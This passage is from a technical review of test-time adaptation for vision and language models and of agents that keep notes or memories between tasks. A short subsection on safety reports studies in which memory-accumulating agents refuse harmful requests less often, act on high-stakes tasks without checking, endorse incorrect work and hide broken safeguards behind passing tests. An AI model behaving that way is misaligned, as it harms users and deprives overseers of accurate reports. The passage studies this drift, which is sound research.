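The increase came entirely from overconfidence. Farina and colleagues attribute it to the cropping, but the filter probably contributes too, because choosing the most confident of 64 views favours views whose confidence is too high by chance. This is why ZERO counts the views' votes and ignores their confidence.

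TPT is likely to worsen overconfidence. Its objective pushes confidence up on every image, but on ImageNet-A its step left the averaged answer unchanged for 95.6% of images, so the accuracy of that answer could rise by at most 4.4 points.

C-TPT, a 2024 variant of TPT, tries to prevent this during tuning by also controlling how widely the class text vectors are spread. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it improves calibration while keeping accuracy the same. But in tests by Huang and colleagues on the four ImageNet variants, C-TPT's accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 59.9% for TPT and 57.2% for unadapted CLIP.

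*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes correcting the confidence after adaptation, which can't change any answers. If adaptation has lowered an image's entropy, the method divides all the adapted logits by the smallest temperature $T \ge 1$ that restores the original entropy. Suppose CLIP gives 60% dog and 40% cat, and the tuned prompt gives 10% dog and 90% cat. A temperature of about 5.4 turns this into 40% dog and 60% cat, so the answer is still cat but the confidence returns to 60%. This works well if the original confidence was about right, as it was on ImageNet. If tuning has made the model more accurate, the restored confidence may be too low.

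### Images of no known class

CLIP's probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes it was given. A photograph of a toaster might have a similarity of only 0.15 to "dog" and 0.12 to "cat". The gap is the same 0.03 as for the real dog earlier, so CLIP again gives "dog" a probability of 95%. The two predictions have the same entropy, but the raw similarities could be used to distinguish them.

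In TDA, such an image can take the place of a real dog in the cache. In GATE, five toasters among 20 equally weighted "dog" images would move the class mean a quarter of the way towards toasters. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested adaptation on streams that contained unknown classes and found that existing methods often did worse than the frozen model, because the harm from the unknown images outweighed the benefit from the rest. Its remedy keeps the classifier frozen and trains a separate detector for unknown images, using the frozen model's outputs as pseudo-labels.

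### Which approach suits which shift

Huang and colleagues ran all their methods in one codebase with the same CLIP model. The table shows average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants (natural shifts), the ten specialised tasks and ImageNet-C:

| Method | What it adapts or adds | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
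| TPT | Text prompt | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | Text vector of each class | **63.0%** | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| ZERO | Votes over crops | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| TDA | Cache of test images | 58.5% | 66.5% | 27.9% |
| OnZeta | Estimated class frequencies | 59.9% | **69.4%** | 29.4% |
| DeYO | Weights of normalisation layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | **35.0%** |

TPS, the best method on natural shifts, uses TPT's filtered crops but adds a learned correction to the text encoder's output vector for each class. The ImageNet variants show familiar classes in unusual styles, so Huang and colleagues think small adjustments to the existing descriptions are enough. On the specialised tasks, whose classes CLIP represents less well, the five best methods all carry information from one image to the next.

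Changing the weights works better on corrupted images. DeYO's lead fits the explanation that noise and blur disturb the low-level statistics that normalisation layers control. The best method that left the encoders frozen was ECALP, which passes labels between similar test images and reached 29.8%. TPT lowered accuracy on all three kinds of noise, for example from 13.3% to 8.9% on Gaussian noise, but raised it by about one point on average on the other twelve corruptions.

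Taking twenty gradient steps instead of one raised TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Using more crops brought a similar gain with only one step. Resetting the prompt for each image was essential. When Huang and colleagues let TPT carry its prompt from image to image, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

They also tested label shift, using streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. Most methods stayed close to the accuracy of unadapted CLIP and got slightly worse as the grouping became stronger. When each class arrived in a single block, MOON reached 71.0% and StatA 53.5%. Both methods classify a batch jointly and exploit the small number of classes in it, so their advantage depends on the order of the images. Some of the same researchers also developed MOON, so an independent test would be desirable.

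## Language models: rewritten inputs, self-labelled examples and stored notes

CLIP takes text alongside an image, but a language model's input is often only text. With black-box access, an adapter can reword the question, put solved examples before it, or add notes from earlier tasks. A language model generates the new text, and it is often the model being adapted, so its mistakes can end up in its own input.

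Keeping notes is a form of online adaptation, so a mistake in the notes can affect every later task. Rewriting a question avoids this risk because it is episodic, meaning nothing is kept for the next question.

### Rewriting unfamiliar text

A classifier trained on Amazon reviews may misjudge a tweet that expresses the same opinion in a different style. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, convert the tweet to the familiar style before a frozen classifier reads it:

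1. Give a language model 16 texts from the source training set, without their labels, together with the new text.
2. Ask for a paraphrase of the new text as if it were one of the examples, changing details if necessary. Generate four such rewrites.
3. Run the classifier on the original and on each rewrite.
4. Average the five sets of class probabilities, or take a vote if the classifier returns only labels.

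A simpler version leaves out the examples and prompts the rewriter only for a paraphrase. The rewriter was Stable Beluga 2, a model with seven billion parameters.

They tested three tasks. The sentiment classifiers learned from Amazon reviews and faced three other collections, one of them from Twitter. The toxicity classifiers learned from comments on a news site and faced three collections of subtler or deliberately difficult abuse. For news topics, the target texts were the original test articles, which GPT-3.5 had turned into social-media posts. The table shows accuracy on the target texts for BERT, a small language model from 2018 that they had trained as a classifier:

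| Task | Original text only | Translated to German and back | Paraphrased | Rewritten in source style | Rewriter as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 57.2% | 50.6% |
| Toxicity | 53.9% | 62.1% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |
| News topics | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |

On sentiment, rewriting recovered about 5 of the 38 points that BERT had lost in moving from Amazon reviews to the new texts, even though the rewriter was worse at the task than BERT. But on toxicity, the rewriter was the better classifier, so using it to classify the texts directly would have been simpler and more accurate.

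Rewriting inputs in the source style gained 4.5 points on average with BERT and 2.7 with T5, a larger model, but lost 0.7 points with Falcon, a seven-billion-parameter language model that classified from examples in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues then compared three models of different sizes with the same design and training data, and found no clear relationship between size and benefit. They suspect that the amount of text a model was trained on matters more. If so, the method would help current language models little, because they were trained on text in almost every style.

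The rewrites barely moved the texts towards the source distribution. On one sentiment dataset, the cosine similarity between the average text vector and that of the Amazon reviews rose only from 0.33 to 0.34 after rewriting. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging over several wordings, as with crops of an image. The quality of the wordings also matters, since randomly inserting or replacing words slightly lowered BERT's average accuracy.

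Rewriting only uncertain inputs saves computation. The method rewrote texts whose prediction entropy exceeded a threshold chosen using labelled source data. On sentiment, it rewrote 57% of the texts and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained by rewriting all of them. On news, it rewrote under 4% of the texts and kept about half of a much smaller gain.

### When rewriting changes the meaning

The prompt allows the rewriter to change details, and some details determine the label. If a rewriter turns an insult into a polite disagreement, a toxicity classifier will correctly label the new text harmless, but that label will be wrong for the original.

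The results suggest that the rewriter softened harsh language, although O'Brien and colleagues did not test that explanation. On a set of adversarial comments, 82% of them toxic, BERT reached 63.0% accuracy with plain paraphrases but only 51.8% with rewrites in the source style. On the other two toxicity sets, the two prompts gave nearly equal results. Across all three sets, rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments. On sentiment, rewriting fixed many more errors than it introduced for positive and neutral texts, but introduced slightly more than it fixed for negative texts.

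They chose news topics partly because a paraphrase is unlikely to change the topic. But GPT-3.5 added the hashtag #Olympics2021 to a story about a swimmer's gold medal from a 2015 dataset. The topic label is still correct because the story is still about sport, but a system that had to extract the year would get it wrong.

The tone of a rewrite can also affect a classifier. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested models that judge whether evidence supports a claim. Hedged wording significantly shifted their confidence, while more emphatic wording had a weaker effect. In two rewriting conditions, the average shift was between 2 and 5 percentage points. Some rewrites also altered the claim itself, so the experimenters checked separately that these cases did not explain the result.

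### Demonstrations from the model's own answers

Language models often answer better after reading a few solved examples, called demonstrations. When none are available, the model can write its own. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), the model first answers every test question several times, with some randomness, writing out its reasoning each time. The method uses the agreement between these answers to discard unreliable solutions and choose demonstrations from the rest. The model then answers the questions again with those demonstrations in its prompt.

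One way to measure agreement is the entropy of the answers, with each answer's share of the samples as its probability. It is 0 when all the samples agree. Choosing examples by this measure is close to choosing pseudo-labels by confidence, as the paper acknowledges, and has the same weakness.

Suppose the model answers three questions ten times each, and the prompt has room for two demonstrations:

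| Question | Answers | Entropy (nats) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many eggs are in 7 boxes of 12? | 84 ten times | 0 | Right |
| A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price? | $96 nine times, $100 once | 0.33 | Wrong |
| How long do two taps take to fill a tank? | The right time six times, three wrong ones 2, 1 and 1 times | 1.09 | Right |

The rule selects the problems about the eggs and the shirt. The shirt originally cost $100, because 20% off $100 is $80, but the model usually adds 20% to $80 and gets $96. Keeping only the majority answer discards the one correct solution to the shirt problem, and ranking by entropy then places the wrong solution above a correct one to the problem about the taps. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten would only measure the 90% agreement more precisely.

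The model can now copy the mistake from the demonstration. If the next question is about the original price of a coat that costs $150 after a 25% discount, the correct answer is $200, but the method in the prompt gives $187.50. If the model could have used either method, the worked solution can tip it toward the wrong one. The stored husky in an image cache caused CLIP's error in much the same way, but here the example supplies a procedure as well as a label.

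*Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) extends the approach to other kinds of task. For classification, it can use the model's class probabilities instead of repeated sampling. Models tend to be more confident about some classes than others, so choosing the most confident answers overall could fill the prompt with one class. To avoid this, the method takes roughly equal numbers from each class. If the model never predicts a class, the method still attaches that class's label to some of the questions. This helps if the model has been failing to predict a class that is present, but if the class is absent, all of its demonstrations are wrong.

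*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) applies unsupervised in-context learning to models that read images as well as text. Such methods keep the model's answers in the prompt, where a bad one is easy to remove, whereas training on majority votes incorporates the answers into the weights.

### Notes from earlier tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often by running code or using other software. It can keep a text file of notes between tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet, from Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, uses the model in two roles. The generator answers question $x_i$ with the help of the current notes $M_i$, and the curator then revises the notes:

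$$\tilde y_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde y_i).$$

The curator has no access to the true answer, so it must judge whether $\tilde y_i$ is correct and then decide what to add, rewrite or delete. A second version also retrieves the three most similar earlier questions, along with the model's own answers to them, and revises the notes before answering.

The most striking result came from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles by itself and 99% with notes. Early on, it wrote a short Python program that tries all the combinations, and the curator saved it. With the same instructions but an empty file, GPT-4o solved 19%, so most of the gain came from reusing the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%. On a 2024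 mathematics exam, however, its accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, or about eight more correct answers out of 30.

Both models date from 2024, and current models need much less help with such problems. Answers to the Game of 24 are also unusually easy to check by doing the arithmetic, so the curator had good evidence even without labels. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, benefited less. Suzgun and colleagues explain that it found too few correct solutions to begin with, so its notes filled up with flawed ones.

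A model that rewrites its notes from scratch can also shorten them so much that accuracy falls. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens (word pieces) long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

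Their own method, ACE, stores the notes as separate items. One copy of the model does the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. An ordinary program then adds the entries to the file, so a single update can't erase the whole file. Each entry has counters for how often it was helpful or harmful, and the program merges near-duplicates.

### What the missing signal costs

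Zhang and colleagues ran ACE with and without true labels, so their results show how much labels contribute. On AppWorld, an agent without labels still gets execution feedback, because code with a mistake often fails visibly. The two financial tasks provide no such feedback. FiNER asks for the correct one of 139 categories for terms in company filings, and Formula asks for calculations with financial quantities. In the table, the model wrote its notes while working through separate training questions, then used the finished notes on the test:

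| Task | Model | No notes | Notes made with labels | Notes made without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| AppWorld (normal tasks only) | GPT-5.1 | 54.2% | 60.2% | 61.3% |
| FiNER | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 78.3% | 71.1% |
| FiNER | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6% | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| FiNER | GPT-5.1 | 73.5% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
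| Formula | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5% | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| Formula | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5% | 88.5% | 84.0% |
| Formula | GPT-5.1 | 73.0% | 84.5% | 76.5% |

With execution feedback, removing the labels reduced the average gain of 9.6 points by 0.7. It reduced the 7.4-point gain on FiNER by 4.7 points and the 15.5-point gain on Formula by 5.0. The proportional loss may have been smaller on Formula because a model can partly check a calculation by redoing it. On FiNER, the model can't tell from the filing that it has chosen the wrong one of 139 categories.

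The losses were larger when the model updated its notes after every test question. With labels, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average on the two financial tasks from 69.1% to 71.8%. Without labels, it lowered the average to 65.4%. It also lowered the financial scores of the other three models tested without labels, by 8.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 for Llama 3.3. ACE was more robust but could still lower accuracy. Using ACE on FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 76.7% with labels and 67.3% without, which is 3.4 points worse than having no notes.

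*Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) ran a similar comparison with a current model, GPT-6 Astra, on physical tasks such as inserting a peg and tightening a nut. The agent worked through 20 scenes of a task in order, starting with an empty working memory. In one condition it learned its official result after each scene, and in the other it didn't. For the chains of scenes that also had a control, the average score over the last five scenes was:

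| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed task memory only | 71.2 |
| Working memory, results hidden | 90.0 |
| Working memory, results shown | 98.0 |

About 70% of the gain remained without the official results, probably because the agent could often see whether an action had worked. The agent also used 23% more tokens per scene. On the four tasks that needed the most precision, the overall success rate was 52.5% with or without the official results.

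Zhang and colleagues also tested how much bad advice ACE can tolerate on FiNER. At regular intervals, they replaced the model that draws the lessons with one told to give harmful advice. Doing this at every fifth step lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%. When all the advice was harmful, accuracy fell to 66.7%, four points below the model without notes. This suggests that ACE can tolerate occasional errors, but a model without labels is more likely to repeat the same error, leaving little in the notes to contradict it.

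### How agents copy what they remember

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that store whole solutions instead of lessons. For each new task, the agent reads its stored solutions to the most similar earlier tasks. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored solution, whether or not that solution was correct. The pattern held for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

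They compared four policies for what to store. The first keeps a fixed set of initial examples, and the second adds every new solution. The third adds only the solutions that a language model judges to be good. The fourth compares each solution with the true answer, so it needs labels. The table shows success rates with GPT-4o-mini:

| Policy | Queries on health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
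|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding everything gave worse results than adding nothing on all three tasks. Filtering with a model nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with the fixed examples. The lack of labels lowered scores by between 2.7 and 13.9 points.

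To isolate the effect of wrong memories, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same earlier tasks but replaced its stored solutions with the correct ones, and it immediately did better. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or a model did the filtering, as new solutions copied old errors and were stored in turn, but it closed when the filter used labels.

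Deleting bad memories doesn't solve the problem if the judge is unreliable. One method deleted any solution that the agent had retrieved several times if the tasks it was used on scored poorly on average. When those tasks were scored against the true answers, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because its scores also led to useful examples being deleted.

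The value of a judge depends on how its errors relate to the agent's. Suppose the agent is right 60% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the memory gains 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of it is right. If the judge shares the agent's errors and approves 90% of the wrong solutions too, the memory gains 54 right ones and 36 wrong ones, so 60% of it is right, which is no better than storing every solution.

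*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) argues that when agents grade their own work, their memories help if solutions that look right usually are right, and become risky if such solutions are often wrong. As *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) summarizes it, evidence can correct such a memory only if it reflects whether the solution is correct and its errors differ enough from the agent's. A program's failure to run meets both conditions, but a second opinion from the same model may meet neither.

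### Wrong rules that return after deletion

An agent can also store general rules that it infers from its attempts. Suppose a household robot writes down that mugs are always in the kitchen cabinet. It then looks for mugs only there, so its records include only mugs found in the cabinet. If someone deletes the rule, the robot may infer it again from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it but don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

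Their remedy is to keep the records of past attempts and discard the rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it deletes when the task is over. The comparison below shows success on new tasks when the agent discarded its guidance and when it stored it:

| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
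| Llama 4 Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Llama 4 Scout completed 29.3% of the household tasks with no memory, so storing its guidance did not improve on that baseline. The stronger model lost much less. Wrong rules did harm even though these agents received a reliable signal after every training task showing whether they had succeeded. That signal applies to the whole attempt, and a successful attempt can still produce a bad rule.

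*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested such lessons by adding them one at a time to an agent's prompt. Many improved performance on similar tasks but harmed it on tasks just outside their scope, and broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated when the agent added lessons in sequence, especially if it kept every lesson that improved performance on the task it came from. *Hippo* (2026) reports a similar decline when an agent keeps adding experience without reconciling it with what it has stored. Performance rises at first but can later fall below that of an agent with no memory.

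### Safety behaviour as memory grows

Training teaches language models to refuse harmful requests, but an agent can come to refuse them less often as it builds up a memory, even though its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured this in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had accumulated memory from its own work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions had fallen by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%.

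*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls this kind of drift memory misevolution. The agent stores attempts that earned good feedback and later retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. The kind of copying that Xiong and colleagues measured would explain the drift, because a memory full of completed tasks contains many examples of the agent doing what it was told.

In experiments with several models, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that storing experience of carrying out tasks in memory made agents less safe. Storing only refusals kept the success rate of attacks lowest, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests and complete fewer ordinary tasks. Storing a mixture of the two partly balanced safety and usefulness. Such systems usually use task success as their proxy, and a refusal completes no task, so filtering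 for success will tend to leave refusals out.

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with and without memory processed the same ordinary emails in the same order, and those with memory consistently accumulated more safety violations. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests for such problems across seven domains and 36 types of risk, and compares the results with those of agents whose memory stays fixed.

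*The Memory Trap* (2026) found the same kind of problem in frontier agents that write their own notes. The experimenters gave agents harmless interactions, then started fresh sessions with or without the resulting memory. Agents with the memory acted on high-stakes tasks without checking, endorsed incorrect work, rejected sound work, and hid broken safeguards behind passing tests. A reasonable preference, such as skipping confirmation for trivial edits, can become dangerous when the agent applies it to high-stakes tasks. Filters for malicious content can't catch a note recording such a preference because it contains no malicious content.

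## How errors build up when one adaptation affects the next

An agent's notes can carry a mistake from one task to the next, and so can anything else an adapter keeps, such as a learned prompt, a running average or a cache of earlier images. Let $s_t$ be this stored state after batch $X_t$, and let $f_\theta$ be the model with frozen weights $\theta$. Online adaptation repeats two steps:

$$s_t = U\bigl(s_{t-1},\, X_t,\, f_\theta(X_t; s_{t-1})\bigr), \qquad \hat y_t = f_\theta(X_t; s_t).$$

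The update rule $U$ typically scores the model's predictions with a proxy objective and changes the state to improve the score. The new state then affects the next predictions, which affect the next update. Freezing $\theta$ doesn't break this loop, because the predictions also depend on the state $s_t$. When Huang and colleagues carried TPT's prompt over from one image to the next, accuracy ended near 3%, even though both of CLIP's encoders were frozen.

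In episodic adaptation, every update starts from the same fixed state $s_0$, so a bad one can't spread beyond the current input or batch.

### Drift without pseudo-labels

Stored state can cause errors even if the adapter never uses the model's predictions. Take the two classes from the recentring example, centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The frozen classifier answers "positive" above zero, and the adapter subtracts a running mean from every input:

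$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,\bar x_t .$$

FOA gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 in its running average of final-layer features. Suppose the inputs have not shifted, but the stream contains only positives. If the batches are large, each has a mean of 2, so the running average after $t$ batches is $m_t = 2(1-0.9^t)$.

| Batches | Running mean | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.6% |
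| 5 | 0.82 | 11.9% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 24.3% |
| 20 | 1.76 | 40.4% |
| Limit | 2 | 50% |

The error approaches 50% because the running mean moves toward the centre of the positives, which leaves half of them on each side of the boundary. Static recentring fails under label shift for the same reason, but the running mean delays the damage. One batch adds only 1.3 points of error, so a short test would miss most of the increase.

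In this example the damage also fades. If ten balanced batches follow the ten positive ones, the running mean falls to 0.45 and the error to 3.4%. The classifier's mistakes never entered the update, so they could not lead to further mistakes.

### When predictions change the state

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) analyses a simple classifier that learns from its own labels. It stores an estimated centre for each of two classes and labels every input with the class that fits it better. It then moves each centre slightly towards the average of the inputs that received its label. The classifier models methods that change weights, but a cache that stores examples under pseudo-labels works in much the same way.

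Suppose the true centres are 0 and 2, and a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs labelled 0 really belong to class 1. The average of the inputs labelled 0 is then roughly $2\epsilon$, so the update raises the estimated centre $c$ whenever

$$\epsilon > \frac{c}{2}.$$

The centre keeps moving towards the other class as long as the share of wrong labels exceeds the fraction of the distance it has already covered. The decision boundary moves with it, so more inputs from class 1 get the label 0, which raises $\epsilon$ again. If the classes are equally common, the process ends with $c=1$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, when a single cluster covers all the data and every input gets the label 0.

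Hoang and colleagues simulated this with 6,000 inputs in batches of ten. Without interference, the classifier stayed accurate. When they flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels at every step, to imitate a difficult stream, the two clusters merged. The classifier could therefore withstand its ordinary mistakes, which were about equally common in both directions, but not repeated mistakes in one direction. They call a model collapsed when it stops predicting classes that still occur, and conclude that only a reset can then restore it.

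### Mixed and ordered streams

Gao and colleagues combined all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream to compare DDA, which is episodic, with Tent, which runs online and changes weights. They varied whether the classes and the corruptions arrived in order or shuffled. The table shows accuracy, with batches of 64 for Tent:

| Method and stream | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
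| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| DDA, any order | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, classes and corruptions in order | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Tent, classes in order, corruptions shuffled | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Tent, classes shuffled, corruptions in order | 7.6% | 43.3% | 48.8% |
| Tent, classes and corruptions shuffled | 3.9% | 44.1% | 51.9% |

With one image per batch, Tent's accuracy never exceeded 3.0%. But it beat DDA by 3 to 8 points with Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T when the classes were shuffled and each batch held 64 images, so carrying information from one batch to the next can be worth the risk under those conditions.

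Tent did much worse with the ResNet-50, and accumulated updates are probably only part of the reason. The ResNet-50's normalisation layers use statistics shared by the whole batch, and Gao and colleagues found that replacing these statistics alone gave 10.3% accuracy on the combined data. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T normalise each image separately, so they avoid that problem.

DDA is stable because it repeats the whole repair for every image, so the computation per image doesn't fall as more images arrive. Gao and colleagues also point out that a method that updates the model could follow a gradual shift, while their fixed diffusion model could not.

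FOA keeps the weights frozen but carries forward its prompt, the distribution from which it draws new prompts, and its running average of features. When Niu and colleagues tested it on a single stream with all 15 corruptions mixed, FOA's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 62.0%, while Tent's fell from 59.6% to 56.9% with the same vision transformer. Sorting the images by class lowered FOA's accuracy about as much as mixing the corruptions did. That test is milder than the drift example, because with 1,000 classes a run of one class lasts only a batch or two and the running average still covers several classes.

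### Conditions that return

A surveillance camera meets the same changes in lighting every day. To imitate this, Hoang and colleagues ran each method through the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, at the highest severity, 20 times in a row. Images of the same class tended to arrive together. The table shows error rates:

| Method | What it changes | 1st visit | 10th visit | 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
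| No adaptation | Nothing | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| LAME | Output probabilities | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| RoTTA | Weights | 24.6% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| RDumb | Weights, with regular resets | 31.1% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| TRIBE | Weights | 15.3% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| PeTTA | Weights, with safeguards | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.0% |

RoTTA did better than the unadapted model for six visits and worse from the seventh on. PeTTA, the method Hoang and colleagues propose, stayed stable. TRIBE did better than PeTTA on this dataset, although its error began to climb when they extended the test to 40 visits. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error rose from 63.6% on the first visit to 79.8% on the tenth and 99.9% on the twentieth, while PeTTA's fell from 65.3% to 60.2%. On a single pass through the corruptions, which is the usual test, TRIBE would have ranked above PeTTA on both datasets.

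Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no collapse when they ran Tent without a reset for 256 batches that cycled through six CIFAR-10-C corruptions. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. This is consistent with the results on recurring conditions because the stream was much shorter. Even at 200 images per batch, the size in their main experiment, the stream would have held only about a third as many images as one of the 20 visits.

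The tests of prompts on frozen models are encouraging but fairly short. The main test of *FOZO* used a stream of 75,000 images without a reset. With two runs per image, accuracy was higher than the unadapted model's on every corruption, including the last (70.1% against 67.4%). But Tent also averaged higher than the unadapted model on that stream (58.3% against 55.6%), so the stream may be too short to expose a method that fails later. In a longer test by Deng and colleagues, FOA's accuracy barely changed over ten rounds of the corruptions, though FOA was limited to two runs per image.

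Hoang and colleagues also tested RoTTA and PeTTA on a stream of 5.1 million images from Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark in which synthetic corruptions blend into one another. RoTTA's error rose from 70% in the first stretch to 100% about halfway through, while PeTTA's stayed between 62% and 68%.

### What an average leaves out

In their main experiment, Guha Majumdar and Saha restarted each method for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average but lowered it in six of the 75. Replacing the normalisation statistics without any gradient steps raised accuracy by 12.2 points on average but lowered it in seven.

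Adaptation lowered accuracy only under mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, for example 1.1 points for Tent on the mildest brightness change. But a camera exposed mostly to mild changes would benefit much less than the average gain implies. Tent gained 5.9 points at the two lowest severities and 21.0 at the two highest.

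Averages over classes can hide larger differences. Hoang and colleagues report how RoTTA and PeTTA classified each CIFAR-10-C class on the twentieth visit:

| True class | Correct with RoTTA | Correct with PeTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 71% | 76% |
| Airplane | 69% | 73% |
| Ship | 41% | 84% |
| Truck | 32% | 82% |
| Frog | 25% | 84% |
| Horse | 21% | 74% |
| Automobile | 17% | 88% |
| Cat | 11% | 72% |
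| Bird | 10% | 75% |
| Dog | 0% | 59% |

RoTTA's overall accuracy of about 30% would be bad for any user, but RoTTA was useless for finding dogs and still tolerable for finding deer. It labelled 44% of the dogs "deer" and 46% of the ships "airplane". Classes whose features were already similar in the original model were the most likely to merge, as the two-centre model predicts, because their centres start closer together. We can therefore partly predict which classes are at risk.

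Averages over sites can also hide failures. Nielen and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from one hospital and adapted them to another, for every pair among five hospitals. Tent raised a ResNet-50's average balanced accuracy across the pairs from 87.4% to 87.9%, but on a substantial fraction of them balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance. These included the pair on which the adapted model missed every tumour.

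Ordinary accuracy, unlike balanced accuracy, can rise during a collapse if the class the model stops predicting is rare. Suppose 5% of slides show a tumour, and a model finds 60% of the tumours and correctly labels 95% of the healthy slides. Its accuracy is 93.3%. If adaptation makes it call every slide healthy, it misses every tumour, but its accuracy rises to 95%. Its balanced accuracy falls from 77.5% to 50%.

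### Resets and anchors

The running-mean example also shows the downside of a safeguard. The table compares a stream of unshifted positives, where adaptation does harm, with a balanced stream whose inputs have all shifted by 1, where adaptation helps. The reset safeguard returns the running mean to zero after every ten batches, and the anchor safeguard subtracts only half of the running mean.

| Rule | Error, only positives | Error, balanced and shifted by 1 |
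|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Running mean, long run | 50% | 2.3% |
| Reset every ten batches, average | 13.4% | 4.4% |
| Anchor, long run | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Both safeguards limit the damage on the first stream but lose part of the benefit on the second, where the discarded estimate was correct, so no setting is best for both streams.

RDumb resets the weights at fixed intervals, and its designers tuned the interval on separate data. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, found that resets at four randomly chosen times preserved accuracy no better than never resetting. Their method, ABR, compares the current model's predictions with those of the previous version on the same images. It acts when the amount of change, $F_t$, starts to rise quickly from its lowest value so far,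 $F_{\min}$. It then restores only part of the source weights:

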